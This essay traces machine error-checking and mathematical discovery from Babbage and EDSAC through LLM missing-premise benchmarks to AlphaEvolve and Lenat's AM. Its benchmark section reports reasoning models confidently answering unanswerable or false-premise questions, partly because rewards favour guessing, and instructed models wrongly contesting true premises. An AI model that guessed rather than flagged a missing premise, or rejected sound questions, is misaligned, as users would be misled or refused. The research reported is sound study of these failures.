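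The politicians' question may have been sensible, though people usually tell the story to mock them. An experienced clerk can sometimes get a right answer from wrong figures. If a parish register shows a man born in 1790 marrying in 1182, the clerk will guess that the year was 1812 and carry on. The politicians may have wanted to know whether the engine, which was meant to replace clerks, could do the same.

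Babbage planned a check of this kind for his Analytical Engine. When the engine needed a logarithm, it would ring a bell, and an attendant would bring a card bearing a number and its logarithm. The engine would compare the number on the card with the number whose logarithm it needed, and ring a louder bell if they differed. This check would not have caught a misprinted logarithm on a card with the right number.

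In *Tools for Brains* (1939), an article for the magazine Astounding Science-Fiction, Leo Vernon stated the complaint most exactly, ten years before Nicolson. He was writing about Bush's differential analyser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which represents the quantities in an equation by the turning of shafts, and about its successor, then under construction. People can set such a machine to solve the wave equation of an atom. If they give it the wrong constants, it will still print the solutions, whether or not they are "physically absurd for an atom".

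In this example every shaft turns as it should, so the fault isn't in the calculation. A physicist who reads that an electron is a foot from its nucleus can tell that something has gone wrong, because he knows roughly how big atoms are. Vernon also reported that such a solution took up to six weeks on an electric desk calculator, and an hour or less on the existing analyser with three people working it. Someone who spends six weeks on a calculation sees every intermediate figure and has time to notice an odd one. The analyser saved that labour but also removed most of the chances to notice that a figure made no sense.

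His article describes a partial answer with some admiration. On the new analyser, a punched tape would set each integrator, the part that adds up a changing quantity. The tape would then run again so that the machine could compare the settings with it. If an integrator's setting was wrong, the machine would check it a second time, and if it was still wrong, a bright lamp would light beside the integrator. Bush said his team had discussed having the machine call out "Yoo-hoo!" but decided that a lamp was enough.

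Bush's team chose to have the lamp check whether the integrators matched the tape. If someone had punched a wrong constant into the tape, the integrator would still have matched it and the lamp would have stayed dark. The team could have added another lamp for electrons more than a certain distance from the nucleus, but someone would first have had to think that electrons might run away, and then choose the distance.

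Someone who notices that a result is nonsense must also find the cause. Burnett-Hall writes in the Computer Conservation Society's journal that nonsense results once held up his project for a month. He blamed a routine of nearly 300 instructions and checked it repeatedly without finding a fault. EDSAC had carried out every instruction correctly. The trouble was in a different subroutine, which used a storage location that its documentation didn't mention.

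### Questions with a piece missing

Each of these checks covers a mistake that somebody foresaw. Language models are a harder case because they often object to absurd questions even though nobody gives them a list of absurdities to look for. Researchers have mostly tested this with reasoning models, which developers train, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to write out their working at length before they answer.

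In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) took problems that had exactly one answer and removed information needed to find it. For example, if a problem gives the number of sprints a runner does each week but not their length, nobody can work out how far he runs. The team made 582 such problems from a set of school arithmetic problems and 58 from harder competition problems. It also made 50 formulas with undefined letters and 300 mismatched problems, such as one that describes Paco's cookies and then asks how many pencils "she" has. A model passed if it pointed out what was missing and either declined to answer or asked for more information. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the responses.

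The table shows some of the results on the school problems. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Passed, premise missing | Length, complete problem | Length, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 53.8% | 148 | 131 |
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
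| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

Most of the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones and wrote far more, though o1 did slightly better than any ordinary model. The models had much less trouble with mismatched problems, such as the one about Paco's pencils. GPT-4o handled 96.3% of these correctly and DeepSeek-R1 84.3%. The models usually noticed when a question plainly didn't belong, but they often missed a gap in one that looked normal.

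The shortest question was "What is the value of a?", with no further information. DeepSeek-R1 worked on it for several minutes, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. This closely resembles Nicolson's story about EDSAC, a machine built three-quarters of a century earlier, though that story was almost certainly false.

In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 raised a doubt in its working about whether the school problem could be solved, on average at about the second step, but it usually answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

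*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same thing more broadly, with 20 models and over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 sets. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and some leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Model size had almost no effect on how often a model declined to answer when it should. In the two reasoning models that the team could compare with the ordinary models they came from, reasoning training made correct refusals 24% less frequent on average, and they fell even in mathematics and science. Letting models reason for longer raised their scores on ordinary problems, but on unanswerable ones it generally made no difference or made them do worse.

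These results fit the distinction between capability and judgement, since the same training improved one and damaged the other. They don't show that training must do this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, declining to answer always scores 0, while a guess may score 1. And if every training problem has an answer, a model gets no practice in recognising problems that don't.

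Schools can have the same effect on children. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils worked out an age from the two numbers, although Fan and colleagues write that people are often immune to such questions. The pupils were accustomed to problems in which they were meant to use the numbers given.

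### Whether newer models still fail

The failures were still common in 2026. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) asked models 350 ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 that contained a false premise, such as that Shor's algorithm solves every problem in a famous class of hard problems (it actually solves particular problems, such as factorising numbers). GPT-5.2 Pro got 81.4% of the ordinary questions and 64.9% of the false-premise questions right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.7% and 65.7%. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Small models can be much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one that runs on the user's own device, and it invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises.

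The widest range of scores comes from BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev of Arena, an organisation that compares AI models. Its second version has 100 questions that use real technical terms but mean nothing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) quotes one about how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. The share of answers that clearly objected to the question ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. More reasoning before answering often didn't improve a model's score.

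I would not rely on the exact ranking, partly because three models mark the answers and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Ashita Orbis' BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, also argues that the test rewards a flat refusal to engage, so the score depends on how a model replies as well as on whether it notices the nonsense. A tactful consultant who recognised that the question about tabs made no sense might still say something about customer retention, and lose marks. But differences in how models reply seem unlikely to explain all of the gap between 2% and 91%.

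An instruction can also easily make a model object more often without making it better at noticing false premises. When *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instructed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to challenge premises, the model contested 74% of the false ones and 57% of the sound ones, denying, for example, that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. Because a model that objected to everything would catch every false premise, any test of this ability needs sensible questions as well as senseless ones.

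Reasoning can also help. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question took a false claim for granted. With the most insistent wording, the model Qwen 3 8B was accurate 36.5% of the time without written reasoning and 55.2% with it. With neutral wording, it was accurate 74.7% of the time without reasoning and 80.0% with it. Perhaps longer reasoning helps with false claims because it gives the model more chances to produce a fact that contradicts them. It can't supply a fact the model has no way of knowing, such as the weight of somebody's dog.

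Training aimed at the problem helps considerably. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with too little information. Training one open model on problems with missing premises raised its rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, still below the 77.8% of cases in which its working mentioned the gap. The team then made the model decide whether a question was answerable before solving it, and stop if it was not. After that, it declined nearly every time it had detected a gap.

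The main part of their reward is 1 for declining an unanswerable question or correctly answering a complete one, −1 for declining a complete one, and 0 for a wrong answer to either. Suppose a model always solves complete problems correctly and the chance of a missing premise is *p*. Its average reward is then *p* − (1 − *p*) for declining and 1 − *p* for answering, so declining is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The researchers set that threshold when they chose the rewards, much as a programmer chose 0.001 for the square root, and a hospital might want a lower one.

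This looks like Bush's lamp again, because people choose what the machine checks, but the check reaches further. The lamp could detect one kind of fault. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trained models on 120,000 problems with missing premises, and the models improved on sets of unanswerable questions that other researchers had written. People chose the kind of fault but didn't foresee each case.

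GPT-5.5 is the newest model named in any of these results. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that it also had trouble with BullshitBench. These results don't show how later models would do.

### Checking a machine that is faster than its checkers

Nicolson had a second worry, separate from the one about discrimination. He asked how mathematicians could tell when the machine went wrong if they couldn't calculate as fast as it did. He thought only the machine could measure its errors.

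The errors he imagined were a bridge 458,763 miles too long and a population for Luton fifteen million times that of London. People would notice those without a computer's help, but a bridge two feet too short is much more dangerous because the figure looks reasonable.

For many calculations, though, checking is far quicker than doing. Take the multiplication that Nicolson himself used to show off EDSAC's speed, 2,598,769,867 × 9,656,438,259. The product is 25,094,860,770,035,141,553, and a clerk can check it in a minute by the old method of casting out nines:

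1. Add the digits of the first number, and keep adding the digits of the result until one is left. They make 67, then 13, then 4.
2. Do the same with the second number. Its digits make 57, then 12, then 3.
3. Multiply the two results. 4 × 3 is 12, which reduces to 3.
4. Reduce the machine's answer in the same way. Its digits make 75, then 12, then 3, so the answer passes.

The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Passing the check doesn't prove an answer right, since about one in nine answers chosen at random would pass, and so would the right digits in the wrong order. But the check catches most faults, and the clerk can do it without using EDSAC or matching its speed.

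Mathematicians now have a much stronger check for proofs. A person or a language model writes the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. It doesn't matter how the proof was produced, or how fast or unreliable its author was. People have to trust only the checker, which can be simple enough for experts to examine line by line. This answers Nicolson, at least for proofs, because a simple machine can catch the errors of a complicated one.

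A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but somebody still has to check that it is the statement they meant. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone writing this in a formal language leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line refutation of what looks like Fermat's theorem. A formal statement about division may also mean something the reader doesn't expect. Lean, a widely used proof checker, gives 12 ÷ 0 the value 0 because its rules require every division to have a value.

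Anyone who knows Fermat's theorem will notice the missing word, but if a new theorem depends on forty new definitions, someone has to read all forty to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

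## Picking the useful combinations out of many

A proof checker can only test a proof that somebody or something has already found. Finding one means picking a few useful steps out of an enormous number of possible ones. Jonathan Swift mocked the idea of leaving this kind of work to a machine long before anyone built a computer. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726, reprinted by Standard Ebooks), Gulliver visits an academy at Lagado where a professor has an engine for writing books. It is a frame twenty feet square, full of small wooden blocks on wires. Paper on the blocks carries every word of the language, in all its forms and in no order. Forty pupils turn forty iron handles to rearrange the words. Thirty-six of them then read along the lines, and when they find three or four words that might make part of a sentence, they dictate them to the other four.

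The professor claims that with his engine the most ignorant person could write books on philosophy, poetry or mathematics "without the least assistance from genius or study". His pupils work at it six hours a day and have filled several large volumes with broken sentences, which he plans to piece together into a complete body of all arts and sciences. He wants the public to pay for five hundred such engines.

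The engine only shuffles words, and the pupils select fragments by grammar, so their volumes must contain a great deal of grammatical nonsense. Whoever pieces the fragments together into a book of philosophy will have to know some philosophy. The professor has therefore only postponed the need for genius or study to the end of the job, and five hundred frames would leave him five hundred times as many fragments to sort.

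### Poincaré's argument

Henri Poincaré, in *L’Invention Mathématique* (1908), made a serious version of this point. He was among the leading mathematicians of his time, and he was explaining to an audience of psychologists in Paris how mathematicians discover things. The part of his argument that concerns machines goes like this:

1. Anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical ideas, and there are far too many to examine in a lifetime.
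2. Most of them have no interest at all.
3. So creating consists in making the few useful combinations and not making the useless ones. "Invention is discernment, choice."
4. The rules that guide this choice are so fine that stating them precisely is almost impossible. Mathematicians feel them rather than formulate them.
5. So no machine, however perfect, could do the work.

In the English translation the combinations are infinite in number, but in the French text printed with it they are "en nombre fini" (finite in number). The argument works either way, as long as there are more combinations than anyone could go through.

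Poincaré called a combination useful if it revealed an unsuspected kinship between facts that people had long known but wrongly thought unrelated. His best example came from his own work. He had spent weeks on what he called Fuchsian functions, then went on a geological excursion and forgot about them. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, went on with a conversation, and checked the idea when he got home. He did not think this gift had much to do with memory or calculation, and he admitted that he couldn't add without making mistakes and would have been a poor chess player.

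He then had to explain what had done the choosing, since he had not been thinking about mathematics at the time. The unconscious mind might have tact and delicacy of its own, but he said he would hate to accept that. He preferred to suppose that it forms a great many combinations blindly, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He added that the earlier weeks of conscious effort had set only certain ideas in motion, like atoms unhooked from a wall, so the unconscious did not have to combine everything with everything. He admitted that the sense of beauty sometimes lets through a false idea that would have been elegant if it were true, so the mathematician has to verify the result afterwards.

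Under this explanation, a machine could do much of the work, since Poincaré treats the combining as automatic and verification follows strict rules. Only selecting the useful combinations, and perhaps choosing the initial ideas, seems to be beyond a mechanism.

Jacques Hadamard, himself a distinguished mathematician, defended this account nearly forty years later in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He concluded from Poincaré that invention is choice and that the sense of scientific beauty governs the choice. He quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who had written that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to recognise what matters among them. He also repeated an observation that the Latin *cogito*, "I think", originally meant to shake together, while *intelligo*, "I understand", meant to select among. At Lagado, the pupils select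 from the combinations produced by turning the handles.

Hadamard considered more ordinary explanations of sudden ideas, such as that a rested mind works better or that a break lets people forget a false start. He accepted that these might account for some discoveries made after months away from a problem, but not for the one at Coutances, because Poincaré wasn't working on anything there and the idea took less than a second.

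All this is evidence about what mathematicians can report. Hadamard himself said that we know the sieve only by its results. People can't say how they recognise a face either, but nobody concludes that the brain has no regular process for doing it. Poincaré's move from the fourth step to the fifth also needs a premise he didn't state, that a machine can apply only rules somebody can formulate. This premise hardly seemed worth stating in 1908, and Hartree still took it for granted on the radio in 1951.

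### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose a problem takes eight steps and offers ten options at each. That makes 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences, and trying one every second would take more than three years. If a rule of thumb narrows each step to the three most promising options, only 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences remain, and trying them all at the same rate would take under two hours.

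Such a rule is called a heuristic. It directs a search to promising places without guaranteeing success, and the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. Suppose only one of the 100 million sequences solves the problem, and the rule keeps the right option among its three nine times out of ten. The chance that it does so at all eight steps is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it keeps the right option 99 times out of 100, the chance rises to 92%. A heuristic used repeatedly therefore has to be very reliable, which gives some support to Poincaré's description of the rules as fine and delicate.

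### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics to find proofs in symbolic logic. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Newell and Simon first described it on 15 June 1956 in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, compares the program's methods with those people use to solve problems, and contrasts them with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used.

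The systematic way to find a proof is to start from the axioms and derive everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until the theorem appears. Newell, Shaw and Simon named this the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys with typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. Like Swift's engine, it produces combinations mechanically, but it needs no pupils to operate it and everything it produces is true.

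The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and worked backwards, mostly in three ways:

- Substitution. It looked for a known statement that would turn into the theorem if something else took the place of its letters.
- Detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known statement "A implies B" and then tried to prove A.
- Chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known statement "A implies B" and then tried to prove "B implies C".

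An early theorem in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, says that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*. One of the axioms says that "*p* or *p*" implies *p*. The proof is short:

1. Put not-*p* for *p* in the axiom. This gives: "not-*p* or not-*p*" implies not-*p*.
2. The book defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" is the same as "*p* implies not-*p*".
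3. Make that replacement in the first line, and the theorem appears.

Someone working forwards from the axiom could substitute anything for *p* in the first step, and nearly every choice would produce a true statement that is useless here. Comparing the axiom with the theorem suggests substituting not-*p*. The theorem determines which substitution is useful, so the program can find it without a sense of beauty.

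History of Information reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica* and found a new and better proof for one of them, number 2.85.

The Logic Theorist's proofs are limited evidence because the theorems belong to a part of logic where heuristics aren't necessary. Anyone can test a statement there by working out whether it holds in every case, and the theorem above has only two cases, *p* true and *p* false. A few years later the logician Hao Wang programmed a systematic method that proved all the theorems of this kind in the book within minutes. The Logic Theorist still showed that a program can select useful steps by rough rules that often work. But its designers had stated all those rules, so it did not address Poincaré's unstated premise.

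### Scoring a position

The goal in draughts is to leave the opponent unable to move, but there is no theorem to work back from, and far too many paths lead to that goal to trace them all. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who studied machine learning in his spare time, put the number of moves to consider at about 10⁴⁰ in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He calculated that a machine examining three billion moves a second would still need 10²¹ centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position using a rule called an evaluation function.

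A very simple evaluation function multiplies the machine's lead in pieces by 10, then adds how many more moves the machine has available than its opponent. In a made-up position, the machine can capture a piece or make a quiet move, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Pieces ahead | Extra moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Takes two pieces back | −1 | 4 | −6 |
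| Capture | Takes one piece back | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Quiet move | First reply | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Quiet move | Second reply | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The highest score in the table is 5, but as Samuel explained, the machine could reach that position only with the opponent's help. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. Capturing is then worth −6 and the quiet move 1, so the program plays the quiet move.

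The choice depends on the weights. If a piece counts for 1 instead of 10, the four scores become 3, 5, 3 and 1. Capturing is now worth 3, and the program will end up a piece down. A person who knows that pieces matter more than mobility can put that into the function, but few people could say whether a piece is worth ten extra moves or seven.

Samuel had the program find the weights. It scored a position directly, then looked several moves ahead and worked back to the score the position should have had. If the second score was higher, the features that favoured the position had probably been given too little weight, so the program increased their weights. It kept 16 features in use and 22 in reserve, and regularly replaced the least informative feature in use with one from the reserve. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version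 won, the copy took on its weights. When the learning version had lost three times, the program set the weight of its most important feature to zero, to move it away from the weights it was stuck on.

The program learned erratically at first. After 28 games, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel wrote that eight or ten hours of play were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it.

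This is evidence against Poincaré's unstated premise. Samuel admitted that he couldn't define, and so couldn't program, some of the concepts expert players seem to use. One of his more useful features, a measure of how the pieces spread out around a diagonal of the board, was unrelated to the usual lore of the game, and he had found it more or less by accident. The program judged positions by a final mixture of weights that nobody had ever stated as a rule. But the evidence is only partial, because a person had to define all 38 features. Samuel tried to think of a way for the program to invent its own and didn't find one.

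Samuel was also critical of his own results. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored several features together, but the program still could not beat masters. A draft epilogue in his computer files, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), reports that even ordinary players learned to lead it into positions where it played very badly. He called its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the method's merit. He thought his worst omission was that no expert had ever told the program how experts think.

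Samuel was therefore proposing to go back to rules that people can state, and the field later had more success moving away from such rules. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself, given the rules of chess but no list of features, and it beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Chess players have since studied its games to work out how it evaluates positions.

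Samuel did fix one rule himself rather than let the program learn it, the rule that it is good to be ahead in pieces. He called this one of the instructions "defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play the give-away game, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and practice would only make it better at that. He gives a second reason in a footnote. The program learned by making its direct score agree with the score it got from looking ahead. It could have achieved perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes, without learning anything about draughts.

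### Programs that propose and score

Recent systems use the same division of labour on problems that nobody has solved. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly altering them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works on mathematics:

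1. A person writes a simple starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a number.
2. A language model takes some of the better candidates and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores these.
4. The higher-scoring ones become the parents of the next round.

They illustrate it with the puzzle of drawing as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. Each of the 1,225 pairs of points may or may not be joined by a line, so the number of possible drawings has 369 digits. The evaluator can be very short, since it only has to count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape. The best drawing has 175 lines, with seven at every point.

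AlphaEvolve changes the program that makes the drawing, whereas a simpler method would start from a random drawing, add or remove one line at a time, and keep whatever raises the score. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that changing the program helps because elegant objects often have short descriptions in code, while the countless ugly drawings that score slightly better than their neighbours often don't. This is a modest counterpart to Poincaré's view that the useful combinations are the beautiful ones, though it comes from the choice of what to search rather than from any feeling. On harder problems, each candidate program is a search method with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best object it can, so one slow request to the language model can start a fast search through millions of possibilities.

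Google DeepMind (2025) reported that on more than 50 open problems the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned how many equal balls can touch a central one at once. Georgiev and colleagues later tested the system on 67 problems and again found that it rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. They also reported cases where it did worse than people had, and said that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. Its main advantage was that it could work through many problems with a few hours' preparation for each.

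The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an openly available system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, has a stricter scorer, the proof checker Lean. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaProof as the last of three systems. First, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

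A sceptic might call a system that writes thousands of programs and discards most of them an improved version of the machine at Lagado, since it makes useless combinations in bulk. Poincaré thought that his own unconscious did the same. Newer systems also need fewer attempts. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of proposals from a language model, while AlphaEvolve, with stronger models and more information in each request, can manage with thousands. Poincaré said that the inventor's real work is to eliminate the useless combinations "or rather to avoid the trouble of making them", and a better model makes fewer of them.

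Some disorder still seems useful. Poincaré had credited the disorder of the unconscious with producing unexpected combinations. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code that computes on encrypted data, only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool, but the ranking is also designed to preserve variety.

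### Which premises survive

Poincaré's first two premises, that the combinations are too many and mostly worthless, are as true of AlphaEvolve as of a mathematician. His fourth premise may also be true of people, because mathematicians still can't say exactly how they know an idea is promising. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because selection doesn't need rules that somebody can state. Samuel's weights were weak evidence for this, since he had supplied the features. AlphaZero is much stronger evidence, and so is the language model inside AlphaEvolve, whose suggestions are far better than random ones.

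AlphaEvolve reverses the arrangement that Poincaré imagined. He thought that the combining was blind and the sieve too delicate to describe. AlphaEvolve's sieve is a few lines of readable code, and whatever resembles a mathematician's feel for the subject is in the part that makes the combinations.

His third premise, that invention is a choice of the *useful*, is the one these systems don't undermine, because something has to define what counts as useful before a search can select for it. The Logic Theorist used the theorem to be proved, Samuel's program used the value of a piece, and AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator greatly affected the results, and that the system sometimes did poorly when a problem had no score that rose smoothly as solutions improved.

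Writing an evaluator can be easy when people already agree on what to count, as with the lines between the 50 points, but it can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues mention a few hours of preparation, but the two figures probably measure different things. Someone can set up a problem in an afternoon and then learn from the first bad answers which constraints are missing.

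None of these evaluators measures what Poincaré meant by useful. Counting the lines in a drawing doesn't show whether the drawing reveals a kinship between two parts of mathematics. Two of AlphaEvolve's constructions did lead to something like this, since each inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors. The evaluators had scored the constructions on size and similar quantities, and it was Tao who decided that they were worth a paper.

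## Judging which results are interesting

A mathematician can ask whether a new theorem helps with a current task, or whether it is worth having at all. AlphaEvolve's evaluators test only the first. Tao answered the second when he decided that two of AlphaEvolve's constructions deserved papers. People who write discovery programs use "interestingness" to mean a result's value to those who study the subject, apart from whether it is true.

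In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy gave an example of a theorem that he thought suited a puzzle column but held no interest for a mathematician. The theorem states that, leaving aside numbers that read the same both ways, only two four-digit numbers are whole multiples of themselves written backwards. They are 8712, which is 4 × 2178, and 9801, which is 9 × 1089.

For over two thousand years, by contrast, mathematicians have prized Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31. The argument takes two lines and works for every list, and a large part of number theory is about how the primes are distributed.

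A proof checker would accept both Euclid's theorem and the one about 8712. A newspaper editor with a small space to fill would be right to prefer the one about 8712, and a machine could make the same choice if someone told it what the editor wanted. It is harder to say how a machine could prefer Euclid's theorem without being given a goal.

### A program that looked for interesting concepts

Douglas Lenat made the best-known early attempt to write a program that judges which results are interesting, as his doctoral project at Stanford. The program, described in *AM* (Lenat, 1976), defined new concepts, looked for patterns in their examples and made conjectures, but proved no theorems. It began with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union, deletion and equality, and no information about numbers.

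AM stored each concept as a form with 25 spaces, which Lenat called facets, for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most of the spaces were blank. AM only chose a space and tried to fill it, guided by about 250 heuristics. If this produced a very interesting new concept, AM gave it a form of its own, with more blanks to fill.

AM soon had far more blanks than it could fill, so it kept an agenda. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey of five such programs, Colton, Bundy and Walsh report that the agenda could hold 4,000 tasks. A task was an action on one facet of one concept, such as finding examples of set equality. The heuristic that proposed a task also gave reasons for it, with numbers attached. AM combined the number of reasons with a weighted sum of the worth of the concept, the facet and the action, giving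 the concept the most weight.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the concept is worth 800, the facet 700 and the action 500. The sum is 400 + 210 + 100, or 710. The same action on the same facet of a concept worth 200 scores 410, so it would wait unless more or better reasons supported it.

AM got a concept's worth partly from rules like these, which Colton and his co-authors paraphrase:

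- A concept is dull if several attempts have turned up few examples.
- A concept is interesting if all its examples pass a test that few things pass.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has reached it in more than one way.
- A combination of two operations is interesting if it has a property that neither has alone.

The route from sets to primes went roughly as follows:

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, because two sets picked at random are hardly ever equal. One of its rules says that a test which nearly everything fails may be worth loosening.
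2. It loosened equality and got "has the same length as".
3. It replaced the members of each set with identical marks, so that a cat, a spoon and a hat became three marks, and so did any other three things. These rows of marks served as numbers.
4. Operations on sets now gave operations on numbers, including multiplication.
5. Another rule says to look at the inverse of an interesting operation. Running multiplication backwards from 12 gives its divisors, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.
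6. A further rule says to look at the things for which an operation gives extreme results. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes.

The last rule also led AM to the other extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of these numbers in 1915, but Lenat had not set out to find them.

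AM also conjectured that every number factorises into primes in only one way. It defined some familiar things strangely. For example, it arrived at pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, by looking for two primes that add up to a third. One of the two must be 2, because two odd primes have an even sum, which can't be prime. The other prime and the sum then differ by 2.

None of the rules in this route mentions primes, so the route is fair evidence that rough general rules can lead a program to a concept that mathematicians value without anyone setting that concept as the goal. But AM also rated other concepts highly, and Lenat was the one who knew which of them mattered. He wrote that whether a concept is worthwhile "can only be judged in hindsight", and that AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own.

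### Where AM stalled, and what its critics said

Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that his program, AM, rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. Colton and his co-authors say that it could invent only about 170. Either way, it did not go on to more advanced number theory. Lenat later said this was because its heuristics came from thinking about sets and simple arithmetic, and grew less useful as the concepts moved away from these. AM could not invent new rules for judging the concepts it created.

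Lenat had also designed AM for use with a person at the keyboard. The user could stop it at any time and name a concept, which marked it as interesting. As Colton and colleagues point out, 33 of the 43 rules for judging a concept only passed on interest from elsewhere, such as a closely related concept. So if Lenat named division, AM became much more likely to reach the number of divisors and then the primes. Lenat acknowledged that a human developer had completed the best examples of AM's work.

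Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published the main criticism in 1984. They argued that Lenat's thesis did not describe the program accurately, and that a reader could not tell how much of a discovery came from general rules and how much from code written with that discovery in mind. Other researchers therefore had little to build on. The doubtful step in the run above is the third, because replacing everything in a set with identical marks is just what someone who already wanted numbers would do.

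Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year, defending AM but moving much of the credit from its heuristics to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. In Lisp, two lists might be defined as equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of one equals the rest of the other. Without the condition that the first items match, the definition picks out lists of the same length, which is a first step toward arithmetic. Lenat and Brown argued that small changes to short Lisp definitions often produce good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related.

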